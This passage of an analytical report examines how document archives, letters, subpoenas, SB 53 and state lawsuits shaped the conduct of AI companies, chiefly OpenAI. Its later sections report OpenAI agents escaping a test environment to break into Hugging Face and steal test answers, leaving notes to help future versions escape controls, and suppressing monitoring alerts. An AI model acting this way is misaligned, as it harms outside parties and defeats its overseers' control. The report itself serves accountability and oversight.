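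Lifland and colleagues were more impressed by a measure that got less attention. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors. Lifland and colleagues predict that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

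These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, and Anthropic has called its 14-day wait an experiment. Still, the figures suggest that campaigners who want more time should care less about when a company starts a training run than about how soon it uses each new model to help develop the next one.

Amodei's claim that six weeks is a long time in this race can also be true, because the delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

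One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether it was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could settle the question more reliably if the company lets them publish what they find.

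The forecasters' estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. A real improvement in security or alignment could be worth far more than three days. According to Ortutay, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic gave a reason for this delay and a date for reviewing it, but has not published the standard its security and alignment must meet before training begins.

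## What published archives and correspondence achieved

A document archive depends more on its contents and less on the names behind it than an open letter does, so even an unknown campaigner can publish one that worries a large company. A company can dismiss a news story based on unnamed sources, but it can't easily deny a dated contract signed by an executive. Readers can also compare the contract with what the executive later said about it.

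Other people can then use the same documents. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins revealed a personal journal kept by the company's president, Greg Brockman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, reports that in March 2026 a judge in a separate copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal. According to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*, the company also had to produce testimony from the Musk case.

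Most of the evidence on AI archives concerns OpenAI, an unusual company that began as a charity, fell out with a wealthy co-founder and lost many employees who disagreed with its direction. A company with fewer angry former insiders would be much harder to document.

### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

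The next day Sam Altman apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

On 22 May Piper published the documents themselves. In one termination letter, OpenAI told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, who became OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement banning criticism. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave the company broad power over what former employees owned.

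The signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about the clause, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But readers could now weigh his denial against the dated original, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested he did know.

Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement. It said it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism.

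This is one of the clearest cases of publicity changing what an AI company did. OpenAI had kept the terms secret, so hardly anyone outside the company could have been pressing it to drop them before the story came out. The change came within days and addressed the exact problem Piper had exposed. Outsiders could also confirm that the company's practice had changed by checking whether former employees had received releases.

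OpenAI might have rewritten the agreement for future leavers without any publicity, since Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month before. But people who had already signed were still bound when Piper's first story appeared. The effect of the documents is harder to separate from the effect of that story. Altman apologised before Piper published the documents, and OpenAI may have decided to release people before it saw them.

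OpenAI also gave up little in making this concession. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, it lost only a threat it could no longer use without a scandal. The releases still made later campaigns easier, because people who had signed the old agreement could now criticise the company without risking their equity.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later controlled a for-profit business. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could try to block the plan.

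| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Musk files his federal lawsuit, which puts emails between OpenAI's founders on the public record |
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, begins a review of the plan |
| February 2025 | Musk and other investors offer $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets |
| March 2025 | A judge refuses Musk's request to block the restructuring before trial |
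| April 2025 | Two coalitions write to the attorneys general |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |
| 18 June 2025 | The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project publish The OpenAI Files |
| 4 August 2025 | A letter asks OpenAI for more transparency, and eventually gathers over 10,000 signatures |
| August 2025 | OpenAI serves subpoenas on several of its critics |
| 27–28 October 2025 | The attorneys general settle their terms, and OpenAI completes the restructuring |

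The emails attracted press coverage but helped Musk less in court. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found them "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that he was likely to win. She also saw evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, which shows that original documents can embarrass the person who publishes them as well as the target.

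The two April coalitions asked for different things. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits wanted the charity to get a fair price for what it was giving up. The second group, Not For Private Gain (2025), argued that the nonprofit should not give up control at any price. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 experts among the signatories of the second group's letter, including nine former OpenAI employees. NBC DFW reported that the group delivered the letter to OpenAI's board the following week.

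OpenAI reversed its plan a few days later, but the letter was probably not the main reason. Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months, and a company would struggle to redesign a restructuring of that size in less than a week. She attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" from herself and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Regulators may also overstate their role, but Jennings and Bonta had the power to stop the deal.

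When OpenAI announced the decision, it said it had heard from civic leaders as well as the attorneys general, so the campaigners probably had some influence. They gave the regulators legal arguments and showed that a tougher position would have public support. Musk's bid may also have helped by putting a price on the charity's assets. Local News Matters thought this had probably caught the attention of the attorneys general.

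### What The OpenAI Files could have changed

The OpenAI Files came out six weeks after the reversal, so they can't have caused it. They also can't have started the Delaware review, which Jennings began eight months before the Files came out, in response to news of OpenAI's plan.

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) compiles material from hundreds of sources, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and groups its findings into four areas of concern. If the archive shaped the final deal, the October terms should address problems in those areas that the attorneys general had not already taken up.

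| Concern in the Files | What happened in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Removing the limit on investors' profits, once set at a maximum of 100 times their investment | OpenAI removed the limit |
| Altman's integrity | No term dealt with his past conduct |
| Transparency and safety | OpenAI must publish annual reports, and a safety committee keeps its power to stop releases |
| Conflicts of interest | Most of the company's directors must be independent |

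The match is poor on the first two concerns and better on the others. But independent directors and public reports are common remedies, and two attorneys general with their own lawyers could easily have thought of them. The attorneys general also had better evidence than the archive, because OpenAI gave them documents during the review and Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

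The archive's clearest effect was to draw attention. Fortune (2025) covered the concerns about OpenAI's leadership and the calls for reform that it contained, and anyone reporting on the restructuring that summer could find the sources in one place. The archive may have influenced the final terms during the four months before the deal, but neither attorney general credited it in their published account of the terms.

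### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's promises to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained similar ones. The main terms are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
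- Within a year, at least two directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board, including the committee's chair.
- The company will publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit will give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or who controls it.

Some of these terms preserved existing arrangements. The committee's authority dates from a board decision of 15 September 2024, before Jennings began her review, and the memorandum describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". Keeping an existing power still counts as a result if OpenAI might otherwise have dropped it, but the campaign shouldn't be credited with creating it.

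The memorandum did make these powers more secure. Disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House and in Seoul have no comparable terms.

Campaigners were nevertheless disappointed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Evidence emerged seven months later at the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review.

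Kolter's testimony is some of the best available evidence about what happens in practice, because he described the company's internal decisions under oath. It doesn't show that the October terms caused the delays, because the committee already had the necessary power and the public doesn't know when or why the committee used it.

Not For Private Gain (2026) published a check of OpenAI's compliance in September, eleven months after the deal. It called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but credited OpenAI for several of the terms.

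| Status in September 2026 | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Not yet due | 2 |

The largest group is the terms that the campaigners presumed OpenAI was keeping because they had no sign that it wasn't. For example, they can't see the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, or find out whether directors have attended their annual training. OpenAI's leaders also have to meet Bonta's office regularly, but those meetings are private, so an attorney general may know that OpenAI is keeping a term when the campaigners who asked for it can't tell.

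The three potential failures also involve judgement. OpenAI has met the written requirement, because its charter contains the rule about considering only the mission. Not For Private Gain doubted that OpenAI was following the rule in practice, because OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that July after a series of earlier warnings. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". That is serious evidence of poor safety decisions, but it doesn't show that directors put profit first, or even that they knew.

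The group found a more practical weakness in the nonprofit's staffing. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known employees dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee has the power to stop a release, but its members all serve part-time and need staff who can tell them when to use it.

A second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board was due by late October 2026. OpenAI appointed two new directors in July, but both also joined the company's board.

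### Letters and replies

A campaigner can also build a record by writing to a company and publishing the letter beside the company's answer. Readers can then easily see exactly what the campaigner asked and whether the company answered a different question. How much the company commits to depends on the kind of answer it gives.

| Response | What it commits the company to | Example |
|---|---|---|
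| States a fact | The fact being true | Altman said he hadn't known about the equity clause |
| Makes a promise | Doing what it promised | Google told Fortune that a missing safety report was "forthcoming" |
| Defends its conduct | A position that critics can test | Google told British parliamentarians that it was keeping its commitments |
| Refuses or says nothing | Very little | 15 of 27 companies didn't answer the Brennan Center about their election promises |

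Factual answers are often the most useful because new evidence can contradict them. If Altman had declined to comment in May 2024, the papers he signed would have been less damaging. Companies' lawyers know this, and a campaigner who treats every answer as a trap will probably get fewer answers.

A developer's refusal to answer a question, or failure to reply, doesn't show that the true answer is embarrassing. But publishing the question can still be useful if the answer later emerges from another source.

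Futurism reports that the August 2025 letter to OpenAI contained seven demands for information about the restructuring and a question about whether the company would keep its legal duty to put humanity before profit. Encode (2025), an AI policy group, said the more than 100 initial signatories included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton. The October terms partly resolve this question about legal duty, because they require the company's directors to ignore investors' interests, but only in safety and security decisions. Nobody has shown that the letter led to this result, and the attorneys general had been pursuing the same issue for months.

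OpenAI had much more to lose by misleading the attorneys general than by misleading its critics, which might result in a bad news story. Bonta agreed not to object only if the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and left out nothing important, so a false statement to him could reopen the deal. This is why a company's letters to regulators are so valuable to an archive. In 2025 a journalist published one in which OpenAI defended the restructuring to Bonta's office and attacked its opponents.

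In September 2026, before OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due, the group Not For Private Gain published eight topics that it said the report should cover. It asked for the contract language that defines a "safety and security" decision, the occasions on which the safety committee had delayed a model, and specific figures for the committee's resources. Because the group published the list before the report came out, readers can use it to check the report for gaps without suspecting that critics chose the topics to suit the report's weaknesses.

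Companies also publish their side of disputes. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* is a running list of posts about the newspaper's copyright case, including one from October 2026 on the briefs that supported OpenAI's position. Companies have as much reason as campaigners to leave out what doesn't help their case, so the best record of a dispute includes the full documents from both sides.

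### The subpoenas

OpenAI also used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena documents from its critics. In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore cites an NBC News report that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas by October 2025.

Among the recipients, Encode had three full-time employees and the Midas Project had only its founder, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man knocked on Johnston's door with legal papers on the evening of 19 August. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

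OpenAI asked for much more than financial information. Johnston says in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that the company in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI asked Calvin for his private communications about SB 53, the bill that became California's AI transparency law. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the bill was under negotiation.

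OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk. Kwon pointed out that Encode had supported Musk in the case and said its funding was not "fully disclosed". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how it fitted with other rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that another OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest.

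The explanation is partly reasonable, because Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, which gave OpenAI a reason to ask who was funding its work. But OpenAI could have asked that without requesting the names of journalists or messages about a state bill. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk, and Johnston said he would have told OpenAI this if it had simply asked.

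Whatever OpenAI intended, demands like these are particularly harmful to people who build archives. A former employee who passes on a document needs to trust that the recipient won't reveal its source, and a campaigner who has been subpoenaed can no longer confidently promise that.

The subpoenas also harmed groups that never had to give OpenAI what it wanted. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage linking it to the lawsuit. "If you wanted to constrain an org's speech," he said, making it uninsurable was one way to do it. This is his own account, and the brokers may have had other concerns, but they would understandably avoid a one-person charity in a legal dispute with one of the world's most valuable private companies. The publicity that embarrassed OpenAI may therefore also have hurt the Midas Project.

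OpenAI also drew criticism from inside the company. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53, then described his experience in a thread on X that went viral on 10 October. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied that it "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk, Goldman reported. Achiam urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Senior employees of AI companies rarely criticise their employers in public, and an outside campaigner could hardly have made the point as effectively.

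OpenAI got little from the nonprofits that have described what happened. Encode replied that it wouldn't hand over any documents because Musk didn't fund it, and by 10 October it had heard nothing more. Field reports that Johnston did not have to produce everything OpenAI had demanded. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge also ruled on 29 August that OpenAI would have to wait to inquire further into Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it.

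On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors didn't get past the first question on their form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn the subpoenas, but the verdict removed most of their purpose.

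The critics kept working. Calvin and four others wrote Not For Private Gain's September 2026 compliance check, and the Midas Project still tracks companies' promises. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons OpenAI has unsettled other nonprofit leaders. Some of the damage may be impossible to observe, because nobody can count the former employees who decided not to share a document or the small groups that chose to investigate a less aggressive company.

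## When the public record reaches regulators and courts

In 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, which had subpoenaed its critics for documents the year before. A state can demand internal records, sue and ask a judge to order changes, and a small non-profit can rarely do any of this effectively. Under state law, a company that breaks a published promise may face a penalty as well as bad press.

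### What SB 53 adds to a promise

SB 53, the California transparency law that took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation in itself.

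The framework must cover subjects including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models the company uses only internally. But the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, so two companies can both obey the law while one is far more careful than the other.

SB 53 also makes late safety reports riskier. By the day it deploys a new model, a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. For a covered model, a 22-day wait like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card could now be illegal. The rule doesn't apply if a company shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google would have struggled to describe a release to hundreds of millions of free users that way. An update needs a new report only if it "substantially" modifies the model, and each company explains in its framework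 how it decides that, so disputes like the one over Deep Think could continue.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. That defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still have broken the duty to follow it.

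California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. In the earlier example, bad publicity posed a $4 million threat. Adding a guaranteed $1 million fine would raise the threat to $5 million, still far too little to make a company accept a delay that costs $500 million. Repeated violations could cost more, though, and a court's finding would make the accusation much harder to dismiss.

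SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the commitments in its published framework, but allows it to withdraw them. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If a campaigner finds a company departing from its published framework, the company may therefore have already changed the framework without yet announcing it. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, as Anthropic may have done in its separate compliance document.

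Some of the most useful evidence goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal models, and all covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to it within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the legislative analysis, amendments removed a requirement to publish the internal assessments. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so a tracker couldn't use it to compare companies.

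### The first allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

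The dispute was over which safeguards that rating required. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes one set as "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them. They are different from safeguards that stop criminals from misusing a model.

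The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

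Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model, where it said the safeguards applied when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

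The timing matters legally because OpenAI may have complied if it was only explaining what its framework had always meant. If it was adding a condition, it may have changed the framework, and SB 53 has a separate procedure for that. SB 53's compliance requirement doesn't specify whose reading of an ambiguous framework should prevail, so a judge would probably have to decide.

OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It couldn't rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked that ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The new model's system card also describes "sustained,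 coherent progress across long horizons", although a model can manage a long coding task without being able to act alone for days.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Almost ten months later, it doesn't appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have looked into the allegation privately and found no violation, or it may never have investigated. So far the campaign has drawn attention and led OpenAI to admit that its rule was ambiguous, but it has led to no known change in practice.

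### From a blog post to a lawsuit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI was trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Over the next four months, officials built a legal case partly from what OpenAI and others had already published.

| Date in 2026 | Record | What it added |
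|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's announcement | The escape and the break-in |
| 24 July | A Reuters report | Earlier warning signs, described by unnamed sources |
| 3 August | A letter from 15 attorneys general | Demands that OpenAI preserve evidence and stop some tests |
| 21 August | OpenAI's post about SB 53 | A request for stricter rules |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report on the incident | Damage to parts of OpenAI's own research systems |
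| 30 September | Bonta's subpoena | A legal demand for information |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | More than 80 losses of control, most of them not public |

The breach immediately revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily say that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now". The February dispute had left a record of the condition that OpenAI said would trigger the safeguards, though the breach doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier, weaker model.

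Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the definition was open to dispute. It refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. When it paused some work on Astra in August, it said that model had reached a critical safety threshold. The framework may have contributed to that pause, but the breach alone gave OpenAI an obvious reason to pause.

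The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, not including California, wrote to Altman 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. They openly relied on "public reporting" and said facts already in the public record suggested possible violations of state and federal law. Every link in the letter leads to OpenAI, Hugging Face or a news organisation.

They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and warned that a court could punish it for failing to do so. Some categories quote OpenAI, including its description of tests that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation". Another covers notes that an AI agent had apparently left to help future versions of itself escape OpenAI's controls. Reuters had reported on those notes ten days earlier, based on a leak.

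The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop running such tests until it could show that it controlled them, and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. OpenAI now had to take the risk of a lawsuit seriously, even though the letter wasn't a court order.

Errors can also spread as people retell a public record. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. But OpenAI had been testing two models internally, and the more capable one was unreleased.

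### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" involve death or injury, or a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to the legislative analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the breach met those conditions.

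In August, OpenAI asked California for stricter regulation, shortly after losing control of its models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models at both stages, along with stronger cybersecurity.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, although its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had denied opposing the bill. Either way, asking for stricter duties was a big change. The breach probably explains that change better than the February allegation does, because OpenAI defended its position in February and asked for new rules only after the attack.

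The request may also have been self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued that expensive monitoring requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the requirements might still be necessary. OpenAI had told California's governor in 2025 that large companies could absorb compliance costs that start-ups often couldn't. Still, OpenAI said it had already done substantial engineering work on security, even though this delayed its research.

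### False reassurance as deception

A state can act on a misleading safety claim without an AI-specific law. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. To show that a company deceived the public about safety, a state needs evidence of what the company told people and evidence that the truth was different. A document archive can supply the company's statements, but the evidence that contradicts them is often inside the company.

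In a deception suit against OpenAI in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General based allegations about the company's public statements on "personal knowledge" and all other allegations on "information and belief". Florida could vouch for what OpenAI had said in public, but had to rely on other people's evidence for the rest. An accurate, dated copy of a company's claims is therefore valuable to a prosecutor even if it contains no secrets.

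In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta calls those assurances misleading because, he alleges, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs that they had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, as the Midas Project had alleged in February, but the caption of his complaint does not cite SB 53.

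OpenAI might argue that some of its assurances covered only its products. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, says that customers' coding agents run in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, with no network access by default. That could be true even if OpenAI's own experiments were much less secure. California will have a stronger case where OpenAI made specific claims about its research environment. This gives campaigners another reason to record exactly which systems a promise covers.

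*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also drew on OpenAI's later publications. In October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A month later it published research that found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Bonta's complaint also quotes current and former employees warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

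Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, an admission that no campaigner had obtained. The company had publicly disclosed 27, at most about a third of them.

Even a state can struggle to get internal evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Other companies' models had caused similar incidents, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

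The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting a million misled customers instead would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta has also asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, and those orders may matter more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on his claims, so the lawsuit hasn't shown that OpenAI deceived anyone or changed how it tests models.

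### When honesty becomes evidence

Campaigners can also take the public record to court themselves. Four days before California's lawsuit, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the non-profits want to stop the companies from developing their technology further.

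Much of the complaint's opening relies on what the companies' leaders have said about AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to summoning a demon. It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The footnotes cite news reports, blog posts and the filing, so the plaintiffs needed no leaked documents for this part.

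Bonta accuses OpenAI of making its work sound safer than it was, while the non-profits use executives' warnings to argue that the work is too dangerous to continue. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to say less about safety. That would make it harder for outsiders to learn about risks, a bad result for campaigners who want more disclosure.

OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face show the weakness of relying on companies to volunteer information. According to the letter from the attorneys general, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI when OpenAI discovered that its products were responsible. It would have been difficult for OpenAI to keep quiet, since the victim already knew about the intrusion. A company that loses control of a model without harming an outsider has much more choice about whether to tell anyone. SB 53 partly guards against this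 by requiring companies to publish their risk assessments.

### Would the states have acted anyway?

Officials would arguably have acted on the break-in alone. An AI system had attacked another company, and the victim had gone to the FBI. Bonta's investigation became public in September, but Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes him saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its restructuring.

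State attorneys general were getting tougher on AI companies before the breach. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a letter from 44 of them in August 2025 about chatbots and children, and another from 42 that December about systems that flatter users or reinforce delusions. The December letter warned of civil and criminal liability. Kentucky also sued over AI chatbots, and California opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026. Given these actions, it would have been surprising if states had ignored an AI system that hacked another company.

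Part of Bonta's case also doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised or published about safety. He alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a claim about interference with rights that a community shares.

In February, the Midas Project alleged a specific violation of a specific rule and could cite a new law, but no public enforcement followed. After the Hugging Face breach, California sued in less than four months. This contrast also supports the view that officials are more likely to act on an incident than on a broken promise. The February allegation was weaker, since the wording was disputed and nobody had been hurt, but that helps to explain the difference.

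The public record probably affected what the states could allege more than whether they acted. Bonta would have had little basis for accusing OpenAI of deception without the company's earlier assurances, and the 15 attorneys general would have had much less to ask about so soon without the press reports and Hugging Face's technical account. But companies and journalists produced most of the records that officials are known to have used, and there is little sign that officials needed a campaign group to find them.

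A state lawsuit against a developer for violating its own safety framework, filed before anyone was harmed, would be much better evidence that campaigns can make promises enforceable. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation gave California a chance to file one, but the state hasn't publicly done so.

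## How credibility changes the effect

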